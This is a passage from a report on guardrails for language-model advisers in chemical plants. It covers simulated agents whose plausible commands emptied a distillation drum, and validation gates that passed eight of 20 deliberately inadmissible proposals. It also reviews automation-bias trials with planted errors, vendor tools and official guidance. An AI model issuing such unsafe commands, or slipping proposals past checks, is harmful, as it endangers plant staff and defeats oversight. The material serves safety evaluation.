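Scenario S09 is a good example of how a sensible-looking command does damage. Vapour from the top of the distillation column condenses and collects in a drum. Some of the liquid returns to the column (the reflux) and the rest leaves as product. The drum's contents change at the rate

condensed liquid − (reflux + product + leak)

In normal operation, the net flow into the drum is 153 − (80 + 73) = 0 kmol an hour. The leak removes another 100. The level controller reduces the flow of product, but even with that flow at zero, the drum would lose about 27 kmol an hour if nothing else changed. To keep the drum from emptying, someone has to reduce the reflux as well.

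Without validation, GPT-5 nano lowered the target for the drum's level, so the controller drew off more product from a drum that was already emptying. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes with no agent.

That command named a real controller, set a permitted value and contained no alarming words, so a filter based on banned phrases or a table of limits would have allowed it. A source-consistency check might also have allowed it if any retrieved record described operators lowering the level in a similar drum. A checker has to work out where the liquid goes to detect the danger.

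The configuration with the digital twin reduced the plant's throughput and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column uses reflux to cool its top, so the higher target reduced the reflux, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended.

Adding information to the prompt did not reliably help. Vyas and Mercangöz chose six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed and added details of the control loops, an operating manual or descriptions of how the process behaves. When the model also had the retrieved plant facts, between zero and four of 12 runs avoided a stop, depending on the addition. Without those facts, none of eight runs did. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept asking for more reflux while the drum was draining, although the prompt contained the relevant information. A stronger model might well do better, since both models are small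 and the scenarios were ones GPT-5 nano had already failed, but the results show that adding the right document to the prompt doesn't guarantee the right advice.

In another scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost capacity. The agents with no validation and those with an LLM judge kept cutting the throughput and changing the pressure target until the drum ran low and the plant stopped. By then, the original fault had ended. A supervisor who asks a new question every few minutes could end up in the same position, even if each answer is reasonable by itself. A guardrail for follow-up questions should therefore take account of the advice the supervisor has already acted on.

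### A perfect twin and a stopped clock

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state and any active faults. No twin of a real plant could match this, because it has to estimate the state from sensors and its equations are never quite right. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test the effect of such errors. Vyas and colleagues add that a twin can test a proposal only against faults that someone has already modelled, which excludes unfamiliar emergencies.

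Llama still had 12 stops even with a perfect twin. A validator can only choose among the actions the model proposes, so it helps little if none of them is good. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal only 3 per cent of the time, so the configuration relied heavily on retries and partial remedies.

The simulated clock also stopped while the model and validator worked. The table gives the average time per decision in seconds.

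| Model and timing of decisions | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 21 | 29 | 167 | 42 | 143 |
| GPT-5 nano, once per event | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B, once per event | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B, once per event | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, once per event | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

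Some of these delays would have been too long to prevent a shutdown. When the reflux pump fails, an unattended plant stops about seven minutes later. In a separate test, monitoring took up to two minutes to confirm that fault, which can leave only about five minutes for a decision. Decisions with the digital twin took an average of more than five and a half minutes with Qwen3 and nearly seven with Mistral. Those two models ran on the researchers' own graphics processor, and faster hardware would shorten these times. GPT-5 nano, which ran on OpenAI's servers, would usually have finished in time.

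The supervisor could probably tolerate a check that takes half a minute, but not one that takes five minutes. A developer could show her the site's emergency procedure immediately while the slower checks run.

### Proposals that should fail

None of the 500 runs could test advice to bypass a trip, because the model had no command for it. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore ran a separate offline test, in which a program submitted a prepared, inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The gates blocked 12:

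- four at T0, for trying to bypass a protective function;
- six at T1, for requesting blowdown (an emergency release of gas) or emergency cooling without the required evidence;
- two at T3, for changing a target without the prescribed steps.

The other eight proposals passed the gates, and the paper does not explain why. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the test does not estimate how the gates would perform on arbitrary proposals. That is fair, but these proposals were meant to be inadmissible, and plant operators should know what was wrong with the eight before relying on the gates.

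The gates also admitted all 20 records from a second program that always chose the best admissible action. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because the program chose only from actions that already met the rules.

The offline test showed more about the agents' limits. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single permitted action kept the plant within its limits, so the program chose to escalate. The test did not try combinations of actions, which might have worked. In such a case, the best answer from an advisory tool could be to say that the problem is beyond what it can recommend, and that the operator should call the duty engineer and prepare to shut down. The main experiment, however, would have counted the shutdown as a failure.

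### What plant-specific rules cost

Describing the plant costs more than running the model. The gates increased GPT-5 nano's token use from about 0.9 million to 4.8 million for 20 scenarios, or 8.0 million with T4, but all 100 of its runs in the second version cost only $1.58 in OpenAI fees.

For *OperAItor*, this description is a knowledge graph of 680 items and 1,157 relations between them, such as which standby belongs to which pump. The gates also need five operating procedures, hazards linked to the 11 interlocks, and rules on the evidence and authority each command requires. Vyas and Mercangöz could generate the gates' rules from the simulator's own definitions. A real plant has no such single source, so its engineers would have to reconcile diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and procedures, some of them informal.

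In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) call this work the largest cost of deployment. Several plants can share the structure of the graph, but each needs its own facts, and people still have to review what software extracts from safety-critical documents. The tutorial treats this as a one-time cost for each plant, which seems optimistic because engineers change equipment and limits throughout a plant's life.

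The rules worth writing depend on which errors are most important to prevent at a given plant. The tutorial distinguishes symbolic checks, which compare a proposal with the plant's recorded structure, from checks that simulate the result. Symbolic checks take almost no computation and catch an invented pump or a forbidden step, but they don't predict how the process will respond, so they miss commands like the one that emptied the drum in S09. The tutorial also advises against using a language-model agent where a rule base already covers the problem, which may include a fair number of the emergencies a plant has written procedures for.

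Adding rules also creates more opportunities for mistakes. *ADMITBench* warns that incomplete procedures or wrong limits in a profile can produce misleading verdicts. An independent engineer should therefore check the profile, especially if the tool's answers draw on the same data.

No independent team has yet tested the gates in this way. Vyas and Mercangöz helped design ADMIT, and the profile they used includes the 20 benchmark scenarios, so the rules fit the test unusually well. However, they reported results unfavourable to the gates, including Qwen3's extra stop and the eight proposals that got through, and published the code and the records of every run.

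### From commands to advice

The experiments in *OperAItor* involved no incident records and no human operator, so they provide no direct evidence about source-consistency checks or what the supervisor would do with a bad answer. Several parts of the design could still be useful in a tool that only advises.

The action record is the easiest to adopt. If the tool had to state the hazard, the current readings and the relevant steps of the procedure before it gave advice, code could check those fields and reject a record that left out a step such as "stop the feed". This check would need a machine-readable procedure, but not a model of the whole plant.

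An evidence ledger would help with the cold-water remedy because it would hold only facts about the supervisor's own reactor, not what happened at the other plant. A rule could require every recommended action to be supported by at least one current reading and a procedure for that reactor, with incident records as background. The accurate quotation from the other plant's record would then not be enough to justify adding water.

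Comparing each action with doing nothing also exposes advice that makes a bad situation worse. A plant that lacks a digital twin fast and accurate enough for live use could make this comparison during development. Engineers would put a simulated reactor through a set of faults, follow the tool's advice exactly, and compare the outcome with that of an unattended reactor. They could run each fault many times, keep the simulation running while the tool answers, and include a simple rule-based system for comparison. These tests would also avoid several weaknesses of the published experiment.

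In the simulation, rejecting advice left the plant to its automatic controls, whereas a supervisor in a control room still has her training and the written procedure. A strict gate may therefore do less harm there than it did in the simulation, provided that it responds quickly and she knows what to do without the tool. She could also refuse a bad recommendation that every gate had passed. No simulation of the plant alone can measure how often she would do so, and it may be less often than a developer hopes because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

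## Studies of people who review the advice

An advisory tool leaves the decision to a person, so the supervisor is the last check on a bad answer. Her value as a safeguard depends on how often she notices wrong advice and whether she still follows correct advice.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias can lead people to disregard information that contradicts a machine's recommendation. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is following bad advice, such as adding cold water to the supervisor's reactor. An error of omission is missing a problem, such as the feed that is still running, because the tool did not mention it.

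Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. To measure both, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the tool's advice and let them change their minds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two rates:

*relative AI reliance* = wrong answers changed to the tool's correct one / all cases where the person was wrong and the tool was right

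*relative self-reliance* = correct answers kept / all cases where the person was right and the tool was wrong

Ideally, both measures would be 100 per cent. Someone who always followed the tool would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

These rates suit questions with a single right answer. Text from a language model can be partly correct, which makes over-reliance harder to measure, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). If the supervisor changed 90 °C to 80 °C but still added the cold water, recording the advice as either accepted or rejected would be misleading. Final answers also don't show whether someone thought about the advice or simply complied, according to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026).

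### Decision support in control rooms

The closest experiments to the supervisor's situation used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, gave 92 participants three faults to handle. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups with increasing support:

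1. paper procedures and an unranked alarm list;
2. paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority;
3. ranked alarms and procedures on screen;
4. all of the third group's support, plus an AI system that detected the fault, warned of its consequences and gave a short procedure for the current state of the plant.

The AI system combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning and did not use a language model. It helped participants react and recover faster in the two simpler scenarios. In the third, where the reactor could overheat during a flood of alarms, there was no clear improvement. Error rates with and without the AI did not differ significantly in any scenario, although the consequences of the second fault were less severe with the AI. The analysis included only 21 people in each of these two groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in errors.

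Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tracked participants' eye movements as they used the same simulator. During critical alarms, people with AI support looked more at its suggestion than at the procedure. They had a lower workload than people without it, but were less aware of what the plant was doing. An older nuclear study, *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, suggests that support might make operators perform worse by giving them too little to think about if they only follow advice, or too much if they have to understand and check one more system.

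Some participants relied on the AI too little. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions. When the two seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. Others used it only when they had no time to work through the procedure, when they also had the least time to check its advice.

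Nuclear researchers have tested decision support for decades. In a 1991 experiment at Halden in Norway, a rule-based expert system improved operators' diagnoses on a full-scale reactor simulator, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) note that there is still little discussion of how to present an AI's diagnosis to operators.

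These experiments tested whether good advice helps operators, but they did not test whether operators catch bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. No published experiment seems to have given plant operators language-model advice containing deliberate errors, so the best evidence comes from medicine.

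### Physicians and planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning.

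Physicians scored an average of 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent when the advice for three of the six cases contained planted errors, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Both groups had sound advice in the other three cases, so if the whole gap came from the cases with errors, it averaged about 23 points on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

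However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI help.

Experience helps reviewers, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

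| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its summary of such trials. A person in charge can therefore disregard correct advice as well as stop bad advice.

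The general tendency probably carries over to chemical plants, because supervisors are also trained professionals who read fluent advice about a case they only partly understand, but the size of the effect may differ. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial had planted errors, far more than a plant would tolerate in a working tool, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that high accuracy can make the remaining errors easier to accept, so better guardrails might make supervisors less watchful. Supervisors also have less time than the physicians, who had over 12 minutes per case. However, they have live instruments, colleagues, written procedures and a trip that may act if they are wrong.

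Everyday use may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics, where a classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians without it. This suggests that the physicians with the chatbot did not simply copy its text, but it does not show that they would have caught its mistakes.

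### Showing the sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the answers came with sources, but still did so 68.2 per cent of the time. Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then see a RAG tool's answer with its citations, judge whether the citations supported it, and give a final answer. The tool's errors were real rather than planted. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3 per cent of the cases where their first answer had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6 per cent of the cases where it had been right.

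The second figure combines cases with very different results. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the citations for the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways.

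If the pattern holds in plants, adding a source-consistency check to human review would help less than it would if the two failed independently. The check removes answers that the records don't support, which people already reject fairly well. It passes the cold-water remedy because the citation is genuine, and the supervisor is then likely to trust the remedy for the same reason.

The display could help by showing the other plant's chemistry beside the quotation and marking any difference from her reactor. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Comparing two named chemicals is easier than working out how a reactor will respond.

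### Ratings, warnings and deciding first

A later trial tested cues similar to a guardrail's flag. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians who received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

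This trial is the best evidence here that a warning helps a professional, though it cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights are also only as reliable as the models behind them. Kohli found that several judges can all be wrong at once, and a green light on a wrong answer could make the supervisor less likely to question it.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the tool was wrong. In an emergency, the supervisor could start the immediate actions in the site procedure, which would also stop the feed, before asking the tool anything.

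### Too many alarms

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from receiving many alarms that need no action. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse, where people stop using an automated aid. An advisory tool could easily have this effect, since nearly three in four flags were false in the earlier filter example.

In the formaldehyde experiment, participants without ranked alarms often had to guess which of the plant's 80 possible alarms mattered. Ranking the alarms significantly reduced errors in the scenario with an alarm flood (*p* = 0.034), but not in the two quieter ones. The reduction came from one of about 30 comparisons between those groups, so it may be a chance result. Participants also found it hard to ignore other alarms. During the flood, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively.

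This evidence concerns too many alarms, not false ones, so developers cannot use it to estimate how many false flags people will tolerate. It supports ranking the flags and reserving the most prominent warning for never events, such as advice to bypass a trip. Colours also need care, since one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because it and the button for closing a window were both blue.

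### What a person adds

The main argument for human review is that people have information the tool lacks. The supervisor may know that a valve sticks or that a contractor is working beside the reactor. In the formaldehyde experiment's hardest scenario, nobody could repair the cooling fault from the control room. The operator had to call for help, which some participants failed to do, and keep the reactor stable until help came.

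Human judgement matters most when written procedures do not cover the situation, but it can be unreliable then too. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) studied five crews of licensed nuclear operators in emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover, and looked for signs that the procedures had biased the crews' decisions. A reviewer who departs from the tool's advice may therefore still be following an unsuitable routine.

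The other main argument is accountability. A supervisor can explain her decision to an investigator and answer for it, and official guidance often recommends human oversight. Accountability is a good reason to leave the decision with her, but it is not evidence that she will catch an error.

### Time pressure and loss of skill

Checking advice takes time. *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Both findings are worrying for someone who has to open two incident records to check advice while a reactor is heating up.

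The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who faced no such emergency, adopted the tool's wrong answer in about 35 per cent of the cases where they had first been right. That is far above the 10 per cent limit for an independent protection layer. Medicine and process safety are only roughly comparable, but a company that counted the supervisor's review as such a layer would need much better evidence from its own staff.

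A reviewer may also become worse at judging advice if she stops solving problems herself. Amazu and colleagues warn in *Managing the unexpected* that operators who spend long periods monitoring automation can be out of touch with the plant when the automation fails. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. There is much less evidence of such harm to plant operators over several years, because the control-room experiments above lasted only hours.

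A plant with a training simulator could address both problems with drills. Trainers would occasionally insert a wrong limit, an unsuitable remedy or a missing instruction into the tool's advice and record how often supervisors caught each type of error. Most sessions would need to contain only sound advice, so that supervisors did not learn to expect errors. Some sessions should leave out the tool, so that supervisors kept practising without it.

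## Deployed tools and official guidance

Honeywell, a large supplier of plant control systems, sells a control-room tool whose advice an expert approves before any emergency occurs. Some other vendors disclose much less about their guardrails. The most relevant official guidance on language models in plants is voluntary.

### Advice approved in advance

Honeywell's tool predicts alarms and warns operators of them, gathers the readings relevant to an alarm, and turns written operating procedures into step-by-step instructions on screen. According to Honeywell's brochure *Experion Operations Assistant*, a subject expert or senior operator approves each analysis and recommended action, and the operator on shift sees only approved material. The plant's data stay on site.

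This works much like an approved list of recommendations. An engineer reviewing the guidance for a loss of cooling could spend an afternoon on it, consult the hazard study and ask colleagues, and so would be far more likely than the supervisor to notice that the advice omits stopping the feed. However, the tool could still show good advice for the wrong fault, or advice approved before the plant changed. The brochure gives no figures on how often reviewers reject a recommendation.

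Honeywell (2026) said in its March launch announcement that language models analyse site data in real time to advise operators of impending problems. It is unclear whether the model only selects approved guidance during an incident or also describes the current situation in new words. New text would need its own guardrails, and the announcement describes none, so a buyer should ask which the model does.

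The tool grew out of refining work with Chevron, which Honeywell (2024) presented as AI that assists human operators. TotalEnergies then tried the tool at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke.

### From advice to action

Honeywell (2026) describes its newer product, Experion Cognition, as making automated decisions as well as recommendations. The company demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi.

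Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) gives the fullest public account, based on a talk by Honeywell's Colin Hams. A small language model reads the plant's written procedures and converts them into automated work instructions. If there is no procedure, the software interviews an engineer to work out the logic. Hams said the tool does not generate guidance "on the fly at runtime", because AI can hallucinate, and that the plant's experts verify every situation before operators can use it. The AI software is separate from the ordinary control system and needs no internet connection.

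The software can take some actions automatically, such as replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Yet in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), a Honeywell director says users can pause the software, review its proposals and decide whether to allow them. Perhaps each plant chooses which actions need approval, but neither article explains this.

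At the Swedish research institute RISE, AI agents monitored a simulated timber dryer while a moisture sensor slowly drifted. None of the models identified the fault, and the timber was damaged without any alarm, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. The test did not involve Honeywell's product, which has a dedicated agent for frozen and drifting sensors. But a buyer could reasonably ask for the same trial, because a wrong replacement value could mislead both the operator and any guardrail that relies on it.

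Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also plan agents that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*.

### Tools that learn from past cases

ControlRooms, a Texas company, sells four agents for chemical and energy plants. One detects unusual patterns in instrument readings, one suggests remedies, one records operators' observations, and one drafts the summary for the next shift. In its September 2026 announcement, ControlRooms says the advice draws on chemical engineering knowledge, plant documents and operating procedures. An early customer, OCI, used the company's software in its US methanol and ammonia plants, according to BIC Magazine's *ControlRooms launches observability platform*.

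The announcement describes no output filter, source-consistency check or expert approval. The company may have some of these, but a buyer can't assume it does. The chief executive says that every alert, voice note and resolution makes the agents smarter. If an operator once bypassed a trip and the batch was unharmed, a tool that learned from this without review could later recommend the bypass. Ren's expert panel, which had to approve changes to an offshore risk tool, is a safeguard against this.

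The closest commercial match to a tool built on incident records may be Emerson's *Ovation AI Root Cause Agent*. It stores past events, the evidence and the engineers' conclusions, then retrieves similar cases when equipment deteriorates. It also compares competing explanations, such as a failing machine, a faulty sensor or a process disturbance. This could help the supervisor interpret a low flow reading, but the records would still need to include the reactor and chemistry involved. Emerson's related assistant for power and water plants, described in *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, runs on site and is meant to support operators rather than replace them.

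Honeywell gives more detail about its agents for regulated quality management. Control Global's *Honeywell's AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* reports that the company lists an audit trail for every action, limits on scope, an escalation path for each exception and human approval of critical decisions. These features are for a different product, so a plant cannot assume that its control-room tool has them.

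### The vendors' figures

All the performance figures for these products come from the companies that sell or use them. The Ruwais figures are from Borouge's announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), and the Port Arthur figures are from Honeywell (2025), which calls them preliminary.

| Product | Published figure | What a buyer would still need to know |
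|---|---|---|
| Operations Assistant, Port Arthur | Five events forecast, 12 minutes ahead of an alarm on average | How many warnings were false, and how many events it missed |
| Operations Assistant, pilot programme | Predictions 5–10 minutes ahead on average | The same, for each site |
| Experion Cognition, Ruwais | Potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs | What the comparison was, and how much of the gain has happened |
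| ControlRooms, over 30 plants | Tens of millions of dollars in benefits | How the company calculated the benefits, and how often the advice was wrong |

Five correct forecasts could come from five warnings or from 500, so without the number of false warnings, nobody can work out what share of warnings deserves an operator's attention. None of these figures measures whether the recommended remedies were safe. Some estimates were also made before deployment. Honeywell expects its AI platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria to bring more than $60 million a year in gross benefits at full capacity, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*. At the time, Honeywell had only announced plans to install the system.

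A few minutes' warning could still give the supervisor time to call an engineer, or the software time to run a slower check. In the *OperAItor* simulations, however, decisions with a digital twin took nearly seven minutes with one model, which could use up the whole warning. Approving the guidance in advance avoids most of that delay.

Plant operators can publish better evidence. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the German chemical company Evonik Oxeno reported in a journal that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received a dashboard of model recommendations. The models combine AI with equations for the process and are not language models. Readers can examine the method, although the result concerns energy rather than safety and other changes could have contributed to it.

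### Why GOV.UK Chat added a filter

*Output guardrails* (2024), a public decision record, explains why the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, added a check on the finished answer. In red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad answers, they had found problems that they did not believe better prompts could fix.

They considered three designs. A separate language-model call for each type of problem would be transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. A single call covering every type would be quicker and cheaper, but its more complex prompt might fail and the reasons for its output would be less clear. A model fine-tuned for the task would probably be accurate but would need a large training set.

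The developers used a single call to GPT-4o to check for inappropriate messages, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. They reported good accuracy in testing, but the record includes no error rates. They did not complete the fine-tuned version for comparison. They worried most about false alarms. Because the pilot was closed to the public, they accepted that the check would miss some inappropriate messages.

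A plant could apply the same reasoning to a trial in which engineers test the tool on old incidents and nobody acts on its answers. That reasoning would not justify failing to catch a recommendation to bypass a trip on a live reactor. The choice of a single call is also worth reconsidering, since models tend to break more rules as a prompt grows. A plant could instead use code to check for the never events and one model call for everything else.

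The developers also chose to show the same message for any failed check rather than one that names the problem. This is simpler to build, but less helpful to the supervisor than a specific message such as "The stored limit for this reactor is 80 °C".

### What CISA and its partners advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official document that deals most directly with these tools. CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

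The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information. Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal, part of a security company that contributed to the guidance, told SC Media that the concern is unpredictability and limited explainability where human safety is at stake.

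On a narrow reading, this does not rule out an advisory tool, because the supervisor makes the decision. The guidance also lists recommendations that support operators as a possible use of AI. But it lists false information reaching the decision-maker as a risk, so leaving the decision to her does not remove the agencies' concern. The distinction between advising and deciding weakens when she has little time and no practical way to check the answer.

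The agencies also describe where companies typically use each kind of AI in terms of the Purdue Model, which numbers plant computing from level 0 (sensors and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). They say language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while other machine-learning models work closer to the equipment. Honeywell's Experion Cognition, however, normally runs at level 3 and can run at level 2. This breaks no rule, since the agencies were describing common practice, but a buyer has more to check than with a tool that reads exported records in an office.

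Several of CISA's recommendations would help with guardrails:

- Test the system away from live production first, then under increasingly realistic conditions.
- Log its inputs and outputs.
- Learn when it fails, and compare its false positives with the base rate of true ones.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to methods without AI.
- Train staff to check its output against other sensors, and to know what to do when it is wrong.
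- Require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

The vendors' announcements do not include the numbers needed to compare false positives with the base rate.

The guidance is weaker on how to test the AI's advice. It deals largely with cybersecurity, and the agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment. The three technical documents they highlight, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover the security of AI or its data rather than whether its advice is correct.

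### Managing changes to the model and the prompt

Chemical plants already have a procedure called management of change, in which staff assess the hazards of a modification before making it. CISA and its partners suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through this procedure. That suits a proposal to alter next month's operating temperature, but it is too slow for a supervisor responding to a cooling failure, unless engineers have approved the possible answers beforehand.

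*5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends treating the introduction of AI as a change, with a hazard assessment and consultation with affected workers before and after launch. The same reasoning applies to later updates, including those that look too minor to need a review, because a one-line edit to the prompt can alter the advice for every reactor on the site.

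| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | It copies limits less accurately, or shares more errors with the judge | All guardrails, with planted errors and ordinary questions |
| New rule in the prompt | The model starts to break an older rule | The whole prompt |
| New incident records | The search returns another plant's remedy | Questions about each reactor |
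| New filter threshold | The filter blocks more sound advice or misses more errors | Both error rates |
| New temperature limit at the plant | Old records and approved guidance still contain the previous limit | The limit table, the records and the approved guidance |

This works only if plant staff know that something has changed, and a model switch can easily go unnoticed, as it did in Yang's experiment. The plant should therefore stay on a fixed model version where it can, require notice of updates, and keep the previous version ready in case a new one fails its tests.

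Honeywell's design keeps the AI software separate from the control system, so a plant can add AI features without disturbing the automatic controls. But a plant that reviews only changes to its controls could overlook an update that alters the advice operators receive.

### Binding duties and voluntary advice

CISA and its partners state that their guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. A company therefore remains responsible for the safety of its plant when advice comes from a language model. For example, its IEC 61511 controls on bypassing a safety instrumented system should apply equally whether the suggestion comes from a colleague or an advisory tool.

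A contract can turn some of the voluntary advice into obligations for the vendor, though this alone would not make the tool safe. The agencies recommend negotiating for details of the AI features, control over how the vendor uses plant data, and the ability to turn features off. A buyer could also ask for advance notice of model changes, access to logs, and error rates from tests on its own plant's questions.

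In the EU, a buyer also has to establish whether the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The buyer should not rely on the word "advisory" in a brochure. The classification may differ between a tool that only displays advice and one that can also replace a sensor reading. The buyer should ask the vendor for its classification and reasons in writing, then have a lawyer check them against how the plant actually uses the tool.

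### How much authority to give the tool

The main argument for wider use is a shortage of experienced staff. In his talk, Hams said about 40 per cent of the industrial workforce would retire within a decade, and that an operator can actively follow only three to five items during a startup or abnormal event. Honeywell argues that its software can give newer operators knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and it expects each operator to take on more responsibilities.

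The people with most to gain from the advice may be the least able to notice when it is wrong, as inexperienced radiologists were in the mammogram experiment. If a company also gives each operator more equipment to watch, then when the tool fails, that person has more to manage and less practice at managing it.

Shah favours a broader role for AI agents, but mainly in work that is less urgent than the supervisor's. Agents could link incident reports, inspections and change requests to find patterns that people miss. She recommends starting with one defined task, an accountable owner and a limited pilot, and giving reviewers a manageable workload and the evidence behind each flag. She would judge success by whether reports lead to action, corrective actions close faster and safety staff spend more time in the field. These measures are better than counting a tool's answers, but none would show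 whether an urgent recommendation was safe.

PSM Report, in *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, prefers AI that is "helpful" but not authoritative. The writer, who uses language models for research and drafting, sees three roles for them: generating ideas, helping to draft and edit, and supporting analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured search for ways a process could go wrong, a model might suggest a cause the team had overlooked, but the team must confirm it. The same requirement would suit the HAZOP agent that UptimeAI (2026) has launched for industrial companies.

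The writer asks whether a professional would sign the output, knowing that an experienced investigator or opposing expert might examine it after an accident. An engineer who approves emergency guidance in advance can reasonably meet that standard because there is time to read the records and correct the draft. The supervisor cannot check a newly written answer that way while her reactor is heating up.
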